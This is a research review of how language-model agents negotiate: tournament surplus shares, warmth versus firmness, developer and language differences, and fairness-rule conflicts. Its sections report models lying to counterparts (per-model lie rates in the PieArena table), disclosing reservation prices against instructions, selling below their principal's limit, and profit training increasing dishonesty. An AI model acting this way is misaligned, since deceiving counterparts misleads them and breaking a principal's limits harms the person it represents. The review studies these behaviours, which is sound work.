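| Buyer | o3 selling | Gemini 2.5 Pro selling | GPT-4.1 selling | Gemini 2.5 Flash selling | DeepSeek-V3 selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3% | 33.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8% | 36.6% | 49.9% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 26.5% | 40.4% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 23.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 47.1% |
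| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 16.8% | 26.8% | 29.8% | 36.5% |

At one extreme, o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash and took 88.4% of the surplus. For the desk with limits of $60 and $100, that means a price of about $95. At the other extreme, o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3 and kept 61.8% of the surplus, which means a price of about $75. Changing which agents bought and sold moved the price by about $20, half of the surplus.

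Yielding buyers did not lose the most when they faced o3, as they should have if o3 had exploited them in particular. Facing o3 instead of DeepSeek-V3 reduced the Flash buyer's share of the surplus by about 25 percentage points, and the o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro buyers' shares by almost 30. The Flash buyer had less to lose, which may explain part of the difference. It also did worse than the o3 buyer against every seller, by between 17 and 29 points, and got only 29.8% even against a copy of itself. Its principal would therefore have gained little by avoiding tough opponents and a lot by using a firmer agent, and every other principal has the same incentive to use one.

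The losses were proportionally largest on cheap items. When the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% of the surplus, compared with 30% in the highest fifth. Against o3, it kept 6% on the cheapest purchases. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a wide gap between the buyer's and seller's limits makes up for poor bargaining, and cheap items tend to have a narrow one. The o3 buyer kept between 44% and 50% at every price level.

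### Sales at a loss

The clearest sign of exploitation comes from the 200 listings where no price was within both sides' limits. When o3 was the buyer, some sellers accepted offers below their own minimum. GPT-4.1 did so in 23 of 200 negotiations (11.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 (9.5%). With any other buyer, sellers made this mistake in at most 0.4% of cases on average. The o3 buyer broke its own limit only once in 1,000 attempts.

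Selling at a loss and settling for a small share are separate weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 took the smallest share of any seller, but it sold to o3 at a loss only once in 200 negotiations. GPT-4.1 took a larger share and was the easiest to push below its limit. An automatic check before signing would stop a sale of the desk below $60, but not a sale at $61 to a buyer who would have paid $100.

### Warm agents in the MIT competition

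Vaccaro and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion: in their competition between agents with the same model but different prompts, warm agents did better overall than cold ones. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and now covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

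Vaccaro and colleagues define warmth as being friendly, sympathetic or sociable, and showing a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, from 0 to 100, and one researcher independently rated some prompts as a check. The researchers compared each agent's results with its warmth and dominance, or assertiveness.

Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression on their counterparts in the chair sale and in the negotiations over a tenancy and a job. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also created more value and earned more points for themselves. When only completed deals are counted, however, warm agents earned fewer points, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they reached.

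Warm agents therefore did better mainly because their talks failed less often. In the tenancy and job negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and it received 500 if the talks failed. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its deals at an average of 1,900 points, and a ruthless one closes 70% at 2,200. The warm agent averages 1,760 points per negotiation and the ruthless one 1,690, even though the ruthless agent earns more per deal.

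MIT Sloan describes two entries that show the difference. The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and treat fairness as irrelevant. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned from listening to get as much value as it could. It closed deals, left a good impression and claimed a lot for itself. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each negotiation by working through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Some entrants gained an advantage by tricking opposing agents into revealing private information.

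The good impressions may matter outside the competition too, because AI agents' ratings of their counterparts correlated with people's ratings (r = 0.54). Friendliness is probably less valuable when the other side has very poor alternatives to a deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, who co-wrote the study, says that such a party may keep negotiating even if it is treated coldly. The competition's agents did have alternatives. In the chair sale, for example, each agent could trade with a used-furniture shop instead at a price it knew.

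The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, so the warm prompts may also have been better written in other ways. All the agents ran on a small 2024 model, and another model might not walk away from a ruthless opponent as readily.

### Is warmth the same as conceding?

The two studies conflict only if warm agents also concede quickly. Bergemann and colleagues measured the agents' offers but did not rate their tone, while Vaccaro and colleagues rated the tone that each prompt asked for. An agent can sympathise with a buyer's tight budget and still refuse to lower the price.

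On this reading, the studies agree that firmer agents got better terms in the deals they closed, and that an agent's total earnings also depended on keeping the other side in the negotiation. Warm language and o3's large price cuts were two ways to do that. Two o3 agents reached agreement in 99.3% of their negotiations, so this kind of toughness rarely led to deadlock, but an outright refusal to concede can. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), two GPT-4o agents instructed to be disagreeable reached agreement only 1% of the time.

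Prompting an agent to be pleasant often changes its offers as well as its wording. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) gave agents different personalities and had them negotiate a refund. Highly agreeable agents gave up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. The agreeable agents also settled more often, the same trade-off that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

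This link may be stronger in AI models than in people. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared people and models in disputes between buyers and sellers. More agreeable GPT-4 agents scored lower both as buyers and as sellers, but among people, none of the measured personality traits was significantly associated with scores. An agreeable person may know how to be pleasant without giving in, whereas a model told to be agreeable may make concessions as part of the role.

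Developers can separate tone from price by not letting the model set the price. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for negotiating freight rates in which ordinary code calculates every offer and the language model only writes the messages, so friendly wording doesn't affect the price offered. A prompt like Therapist 2.0's is an easier way to ask for both warmth and firmness, but it relies on the model to follow it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly despite advice to do so gradually.

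### How far are agents from ideal play?

A tournament ranks agents against each other, so the winner may be the best of a weak field. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses a fixed standard instead. It places agents in auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. For each game, the researchers can calculate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They compare the agents' results with this equilibrium and test the agents against both rational opponents and opponents designed to exploit them.

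In the equilibrium of the sealed-offer game from Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the desk's seller asks $65, the buyer bids $75, and they trade at the midpoint of $70. If the buyer's agent bids $90 instead, the price rises to $77.50, so conceding too much costs its principal $7.50. A seller who has learned that the agent bids this way can ask $89 and sell at $89.50. The buyer's loss to such a seller measures how exploitable the agent is, and a test against ordinary opponents would miss it.

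The workshop paper reports that the agents systematically conceded too much, were vulnerable to anchoring and pressure, and often produced inefficient results even in simple games. This supports the view that agents that concede easily can be exploited, though departing from equilibrium is not always a mistake. In a standard public goods game, self-interested players contribute nothing in equilibrium, but the group does better if everyone contributes. Conceding too much in a sale is harder to defend, because the other side gains what the agent gives up.

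Aggressive tactics already worked on earlier models. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games, and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Agents that pretended to be desperate improved their results by 20% against a standard GPT-4. Insults could work too. In one game, two agents had to agree on how to split $100 or both would get nothing. One offered $50, the other mocked the offer, and the first raised it to $60. Ruthless agents did worse in the MIT competition, perhaps because their opponents had something to fall back on, which would fit Curhan's point about poor alternatives.

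Some of the concessions in NegotiationArena were mistakes. In one type of game, the seller's limit was 40 and the buyer's was 60. GPT-4 bought at an average price of 41, which gave it 95% of the surplus, but in 20% of its games of this type, GPT-3.5 appeared to treat 40, its cost of production, as the exact price it was supposed to sell for. In another game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 an even split of $100, and GPT-3.5 replied with a proposal that broke the rules. GPT-4 pointed out the confusion but then raised its offer to $60, giving up $10 without any pressure from a tough opponent.

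### Does training for helpfulness make models give in?

Bergemann and colleagues suggest that models bargain poorly because their training rewards fluency and agreeableness, and they warn against "helpful and agreeable" defaults in competitive settings. They attribute this to pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text, but a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a more likely source. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more common. If people prefer accommodating answers, a model may learn to accommodate whoever it is talking to. In a negotiation, that is the opponent, and each concession leaves the principal worse off.

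Models become tougher when training rewards bargaining results. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compared a small model's haggling before and after such training. In one sale, the model was buying an item listed at $275, with a target price of $209. Before training, it opened at $209, which left it no room to negotiate, and paid the full $275. After training, it opened lower, conceded gradually and was less likely to give in when the seller refused an offer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that aggressive opening offers and firmer counteroffers emerged when the reward was the economic surplus, and presents this as a cure for excessive politeness. Bergemann and colleagues also roughly doubled the surplus shares of two small Qwen models by training them to imitate a better bargainer.

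These experiments show that developers can change how readily a model concedes, but not why it conceded before. Training on bargaining results may remove a habit of politeness or teach a skill the model lacked.

Comparisons with people also suggest that models are more accommodating. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several language models in the same trading games. According to the summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the models made conservative proposals that were usually accepted, while people held out for more and were rejected more often. Groups of models and groups of people achieved similar total surplus, but a model's caution could still leave it with a smaller share when it bargains with a tougher outsider.

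The Yale results are difficult to explain by helpfulness training alone. OpenAI trains its models to be helpful, yet o3 bargained harder than any other model in the tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from the same company and generation, but as buyers Pro kept 44.9% of the surplus and Flash kept 24.3%. Flash was also a competitive seller, although a general tendency to please should have weakened it in both roles. Differences in capability more easily explain the gap between the two Gemini models, but not why Flash was so much weaker as a buyer than as a seller.

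*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found even larger differences among models from one company. On an index of how rigidly negotiators stuck to their offers, people scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. Several OpenAI models also revealed their reservation prices early when selling, against their instructions. The cause could be a tendency to please or trouble following instructions over a long conversation.

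Some agents seem to lack strategy more than firmness. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side cared about in negotiations with several issues. The agents understood and responded to this information, but they did not reliably ask for something valuable in return for concessions, so the opening offers largely determined the final terms. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

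*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that off-the-shelf models tried to lie about their private information but could not make good use of knowing more than the other side. If a model lies for its principal and still gets a poor price, making it less polite would not fix the problem. Training the models to maximise profit got them better deals but also made them more dishonest.

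Better reasoning helps in some cases. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who reported that models played substantially more rationally when given a step-by-step procedure for calculating a game's equilibrium. The procedure did not change the models' training, so at least some of their earlier errors came from failing to work out the best move.

Researchers could test the effect of helpfulness training directly by having the same model bargain before and after that training, against the same opponents and with the same limits. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares the same models before and after alignment training, in games that include bargaining over sums from $100 to $1 million. Its conclusion is about whether alignment makes models behave more like real people or more as people are supposed to behave.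 A model could move in either direction and still concede too much, so a test of exploitability would also have to record how much of the surplus each version keeps against a tough opponent.

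## Do models from different labs and countries bargain differently?

Models bargain differently even with the same prompt, and some of the differences correlate with the developer. There is little evidence that a model's country of origin matters. The language of a negotiation can matter a lot, even for the same model.

### Six models in the same three games

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from rival developers bargain alike, as they would if every capable model worked out the best way to bargain. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played three games from NegotiationArena: a sale, the division of a sum that both sides lose if they fail to agree, and a barter game.

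In the sale, the seller's minimum price was 40 and the buyer's maximum was 60. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six models, including itself. Average profits varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed how to divide the sum with GPT-4.1 mini, it kept an average of 83 out of 100.

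The researchers also had models bargain with copies of themselves, with gaps of 10 to 90 between the buyer's and seller's limits. Sellers did better when the gap was narrow and buyers did better when it was wide, but the advantage shifted at a gap of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues suggest that Gemini places a higher value on an item when it is the seller. A simpler explanation is that a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit picks a familiar round number, so a buyer with a high limit keeps the difference. Opening prices did bunch at 50 and other multiples of 5, even though the sellers' costs varied.

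Opening prices also predicted final prices closely, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anchoring probably explains much of this correlation, but some would arise anyway because the researchers rescaled both prices by the same two limits, which changed from game to game.

These results show that models have different styles, but not that developers do. The experiment included only one Anthropic model, and models from one developer can bargain very differently, as the two Gemini buyers did in the Yale tournament.

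### Thirteen models in business-school cases

*PieArena* offers a better comparison of developers because it includes several models from most of them. It uses cases adapted from an MBA negotiation course. The study started with 326 models and kept the 13 that passed basic tests, such as whether a model walks away when no deal could suit both sides. It collected more than 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 sessions with students. Since the screening removed the least reliable models, the differences across the whole market are probably larger than those among the 13.

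The models competed in three cases: a haggle over the price of clearing storm debris, a job offer with seven issues to negotiate, and a licence for a health compound. The licence involved one payment up front and another if regulators approved the product. The inventor thought approval more likely than the company did, so both could gain by moving money from the first payment to the second.

To rank the models, the researchers took the difference between the two surplus shares in each negotiation and fitted this equation to all the results at once:

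expected difference = g(skill of A − skill of B + effect of speaking first + effect of the role)

Here g is an S-shaped curve. The extra terms stop a model from ranking higher just because it spoke first or had the easier role. The order of the games cannot affect the ranking, as it can with an Elo rating, which changes after every game.

GPT-5 came first overall and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, the only Chinese model, came last. The results also depended heavily on the type of case. The table shows ten of the models without a harness:

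| Model | Developer | Surplus share, price only | Surplus share, several issues | Lie rate, price only | Lie rate, several issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 63.1% | 55.7% | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 51.0% | 49.8% | 35.4% | 33.2% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 51.3% | 36.5% | 46.8% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 44.7% | 58.9% | 36.2% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 53.6% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
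| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 52.1% | 56.1% | 24.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 52.1% | 47.1% | 29.7% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 55.7% | 55.1% | 22.7% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 52.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | Baidu | 36.0% | 42.4% | 39.9% | 13.9% |

In *PieArena*, both Claude models did 12 to 14 points better when there were several issues to trade than when only the price was open. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest share of all 13 models in the cases with several issues but was eleventh on price alone. All four OpenAI models did better on price alone, though GPT-5.2 only slightly, and xAI's four models did about equally well in both. This is the study's clearest sign that models from the same developer share a bargaining style. However, only one case was about price alone, so the pattern may partly reflect that case.

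The students did better against GPT-5 when there was more to trade. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in a balanced sample of 68 deals with students. GPT-5 was always the buyer, which may account for some of this advantage. In the seven-issue job case, GPT-5 had a harness and the students had just been coached on such negotiations. The students took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 deals, which was not significantly more than GPT-5 took.

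### Lies, rules and arithmetic

Models usually lied more often when they negotiated only the price, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied twice as often when they negotiated several issues. Lying was associated with only a small gain. Across 3,270 deals with several issues, a side with a lie rate of 100% would be expected to take about 3 points more of the surplus than if it lied no more than its opponent.

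Agents with a better reputation, as judged from the transcripts, took a smaller share. The models' average reputations differed by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to roughly 2 points of surplus. The negative relationship fits the earlier finding that warm agents earn less per deal, but an agent may also gain a good reputation by conceding.

Limit violations were rare after the screening. ERNIE-4.5 had the highest rate, at 5%, and seven of the 13 models had none. The two Claude models had trouble with formatting, with only 68% of Opus 4.5's final contracts and 62% of Sonnet 4.5's in the required format. The rest often failed because the model added an explanation to an otherwise correct form. A person would barely notice the addition, but an automated marketplace might reject the deal because of it.

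GPT-5.2 calculated the value of multi-issue deals correctly every time, while GPT-4.1 did so 5% of the time. Accuracy rose from 15% for Grok 3 to 94% for Grok 4, so a developer's newer model can behave very differently from its older one. Better arithmetic did not predict a larger share of the surplus in an analysis that controlled for which models were playing.

### How much does a harness change?

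Before each message, the *PieArena* harness has the model summarise the offers so far, infer the other side's priorities and limits, and then write a private plan for the round. In the self-play comparison with people described earlier, six of the 13 models created significantly more surplus with the harness. Grok 3 gained the most, rising from 85.4% to 96.2% of the maximum surplus. GPT-5 had little room to improve because it already reached 96.0% without the harness. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%.

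Giving both sides the harness changed which models did well when different models negotiated with each other. In the cases with several issues, ERNIE-4.5's share rose from 42.4% to 53.1%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 58.9% to 50.8%, erasing most of the advantage that had made it the leader. In the price-only cases, ERNIE-4.5's share stayed at 36%. A company that chooses a model from a leaderboard may find that the ranking changes once it adds its own software.

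### Does cooperation depend on the developer?

The broadest comparison of developers uses simple games instead of open negotiation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

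The models were similarly good at coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four larger models all had rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. In the last of ten rounds, when the other player can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro always defected.

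These tendencies can change quickly. Cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. In OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so their individual figures are less certain.

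How often a model cooperated did not predict how much it asked for when bargaining. In games between models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, whether a model cooperated often or rarely. So a developer's reputation for cooperative models is a poor guide to the price its agent will accept.

### Could behaviour documents explain the differences?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. If a developer trains a model on answers that follow such a document, the document becomes part of the model's value prior and may affect how it bargains. Suppose a buyer asks the seller's agent from the desk example for its lowest price, which is $60. An agent willing to bluff might say $90. An agent whose training discourages lies but allows secrets would decline to answer. An agent that learned to be open with everyone might say $60 and lose almost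 all the surplus. Training that stresses concern for everyone in a conversation could also make an agent stop at an even split when it could get more.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models reason so much alike because Anthropic trains them on written principles, but the experiment cannot establish the cause. The effect of such a document may also be limited. Anthropic's principles call for honesty, yet in *PieArena* Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest lie rate of all 13 models when bargaining over price alone. Models from one developer also varied widely. In the cases with several issues, the lie rate was 6.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 33.2% for its GPT-5.2. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different documents, then have them bargain against the same opponents.

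### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones.

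Prompting the models in Chinese or telling them they were Chinese also had small effects, about 0.04 each on the same survey. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the models learned these values from largely English training text and from training methods that stress harmlessness. Some Chinese models may also have learned from the output of American ones.

Results differ on other measures. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models' moral judgements differed between regions, but also among American companies and between Chinese models for domestic and international users. European models have received less attention. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) included some in a test on US political questions and found no significant link between a model's region and its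 ideology.

These surveys are weak evidence about bargaining. The answers that most distinguished the models from Chinese people concerned care for others, sexuality, corporal punishment and benefit fraud, and a model could hold any view on these and still bargain hard. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) comes closer because it has agents with value profiles from different regions negotiate, but over the values themselves, not over money. None of these studies measures both a model's stated values and its bargaining results while holding capability fixed, so inferring one from the other is guesswork for now.

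### What a Chinese model's rank can show

Differences between Chinese companies' models are another reason not to treat them as a group. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models from four Chinese companies to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A single OpenAI model turned all the strategies into code, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the results. The strategies then competed in simulated populations where successful ones spread.

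Aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four Western models ranged from 2% to 14% in an earlier experiment with a different coding step, and each group averaged 5%. Because the researchers told each model which attitude to adopt, the test shows how well its aggressive strategies compete with its other strategies, not how aggressive it is by default.

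DeepSeek-V3's small share as a seller in the Yale tournament is no evidence about Chinese values, because it was the only Chinese model there and its nationality cannot be separated from its capability or training. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong bargainer in the retail experiment that Stanford described. Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller among three flagships in supply contracts, but its strategies resisted aggressive takeovers better than those of the other three Chinese models. ERNIE-4.5 came last in *PieArena*, yet it took more than half of the surplus in multi-issue cases when given a harness for planning. The harness is unlikely to have changed the model's values, so much of its earlier weakness probably came from poor planning.

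### The same agent in another language

The language of a negotiation can change the result even when the model and the goods stay the same. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 items from Craigslist, in English and in Korean. The agents reached agreement in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

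Buyers opened at almost the same price in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers conceded much more afterwards. If a buyer hoped to pay $100 for a bicycle and the seller hoped for $200, the average price would be about $151 in English and $126 in Korean. These averages cover only completed deals, and more of the Korean negotiations ended in a deal, so they don't isolate the effect of language on price.

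The difference between English and Korean depended on the buyer's instructions. Buyers told to be cooperative reached agreement 98.6% of the time in both languages. Buyers given no personality did so 25.0% of the time in English and 73.6% in Korean. Many buyers negotiating in English treated their target price as a hard limit and walked away, so a clearer prompt might reduce the gap. Translating the instructions may also have changed their strength, since a word such as "headstrong" may sound stronger in one language than the other. With Qwen3.7 Flash, agreement was 13.9 percentage points higher in Korean, but the uncertainty range included zero.

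The same models can bargain differently in different languages. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati with four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When one agent proposed how to divide a sum, the other accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. Opening offers averaged 43 out of 100 in English and 38 in Punjabi. In a barter game, agents exchanged about 16% more goods in the Indian languages but ended up no better off.

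Language made little difference to how buyers and sellers split the gains from a sale. Of a surplus of 20, sellers got an average of 7.1 in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, which was not a statistically significant difference. The choice of model mattered far more. As a seller in English, GPT-4o kept at least 19 of the 20, while GPT-3.5 kept less than 1.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. Together with the Korean and Indian results, this suggests that switching away from English does not make agents consistently more or less accommodating. A company that sells in several countries would need to test its agent in each language. In the Korean experiment, both agents always spoke the same language, so it did not test whether a Korean-speaking seller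 would concede as much to an English-speaking buyer.

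## What happens when agents disagree about what is fair?

Two agents that both aim for a fair deal can end up with no deal if they define fairness differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) shows this failure in small agents trained to play simple games. There is no direct evidence of it in today's language models, which seem more likely to accept a lopsided deal than to break off talks over fairness.

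### Four rules for one division

Suppose firms A and B must divide 20 hours on a shared machine. A earns $1,000 for each hour it gets, and B earns $500. They cannot pay each other, and if they fail to agree, neither can use the machine. If A gets x hours, A gains x and B gains 10 − x/2, in thousands of dollars. The table shows the results of four bargaining solutions, where a and b are A's and B's gains over no deal. In the last column, A can use at most 12 hours.

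| Rule | Deal it selects | Gains of A and B | Gains if A can use only 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest a × b | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Efficient deal with a/(A's largest possible gain) = b/(B's largest possible gain) | 10 and 5 | 7.5 and 6.25 |
| Egalitarian | Largest value of the smaller gain, min(a, b) | 6.67 and 6.67 | 6.67 and 6.67 |
| Utilitarian | Largest a + b | 20 and 0 | 12 and 4 |

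Nash's rule balances percentage changes in the agents' gains. When A gains 10 and B gains 5, one more hour for A would raise A's gain by 10% and cut B's by 10%. If A had 8 hours, one more would raise A's gain by 12.5% and cut B's by about 8%, so the rule would give A that hour.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could get. Here each firm gets half of its maximum. If A can use only 12 hours, A's maximum falls and so does its fair share. Nash's solution stays the same, because the firms would not have chosen the lost options anyway.

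The egalitarian rule equalises the gains, so it needs a common unit to compare them. Dollars may be the wrong unit. If B is a small charity to which $500 matters as much as $1,000 does to A, equal gains would mean 10 hours each. The utilitarian rule also needs a common unit. It gives A the whole machine because A earns more per hour, so B gains nothing by agreeing.

If the firms could pay each other, A could take all 20 hours and give B $10,000. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all select that deal. Disagreement about fairness is therefore a bigger problem when agents divide hours, dates or duties than when they can pay each other.

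Now suppose A's agent follows Nash's rule and insists on a gain of 10, while B's agent follows the egalitarian rule and insists on 6.67. A needs 10 hours and B needs 13.33, but there are only 20. The agents can't agree, even though many deals would benefit both firms. If A got 8 hours and B got 12, for example, they would gain 8 and 6. Both firms know all the numbers, so secret reservation prices did not cause the breakdown.

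The opposite pairing causes no conflict. If A's agent is egalitarian and B's follows Nash, they ask for 6.67 and 5 hours, which leaves 3.33 hours unclaimed. The agents clash only when each follows a rule that favours its own side, but a self-interested principal would tend to choose such a rule.

### Agents that cooperate only with their own kind

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for conflict between agents trained on different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial deals. A developer that tests an agent against copies of that agent may see only cooperation, and the conflict appears only when the agent meets one from another developer.

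They illustrate this with two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The table gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the larger total payoff, so a utilitarian agent chooses it. An egalitarian agent chooses Stravinsky because it is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin that both players can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a coin toss would satisfy every rule that treats the players alike. Normative disagreement therefore arises in asymmetric games, where the players' positions differ.

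The experiments used two training methods. In one, called LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. In the other, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent works out the best joint plan under a given fairness rule, follows its part and punishes a partner that departs from the plan. Some tit-for-tat agents used the utilitarian rule, and others used a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality.

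Agents trained separately usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated concert game and a coin-collecting game, which have several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse together if they had the same fairness rule and much worse if they had different ones.

In the coin-collecting game, a score of 1 meant an ideal result under at least one of the two rules, and 0 meant complete failure. Tit-for-tat agents that shared a rule scored 0.82 or 0.95. Agents with different rules scored 0.12, but 0.92 when they swapped rules. Similarly, in the machine example, the same two rules conflict or are compatible depending on which side uses which.

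Agents can end up with a fairness rule that their developer never chose. The LOLA agents had no explicit rule, but separate training runs of the concert game settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate with each other. Some tit-for-tat agents also punished partners for cheating when the partners were only following a different fairness rule.

### Accepting more than one norm

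To address this, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which accept several fairness rules. If the partner seems to be following another rule on the agent's list, the agent picks again from the list, which it did at random in the experiments. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules on its list. In the coin-collecting game, letting one of two clashing agents accept both rules raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

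However, a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility. If player 1's agent accepts either concert and player 2's accepts only Stravinsky, they will go to Stravinsky, and player 1 gets 2 instead of 4. That is better than nothing for player 1, but it rewards player 2 for being inflexible. If both principals see this and choose inflexible agents, neither gets anything.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no agent can avoid this trade-off completely. Suppose player 2's agent enforces Stravinsky so well that player 1 can never average more than 2 per round against it, and player 1's agent enforces Bach so well that player 2 can never average more than 1. When these two agents meet, their combined average is at most 3 per round, compared with 5 if they both played Bach or 4 if they both played Stravinsky. To do better, at least one agent has to be willing to give way, and then some opponents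 can take advantage of it.

The agents in these experiments were small neural networks that knew each other's payoffs and chose from a fixed list of rules. Language models can also discuss which principle to use. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to have these discussions, but an agent could argue for whichever principle benefits the party it represents.

### Making failure less costly

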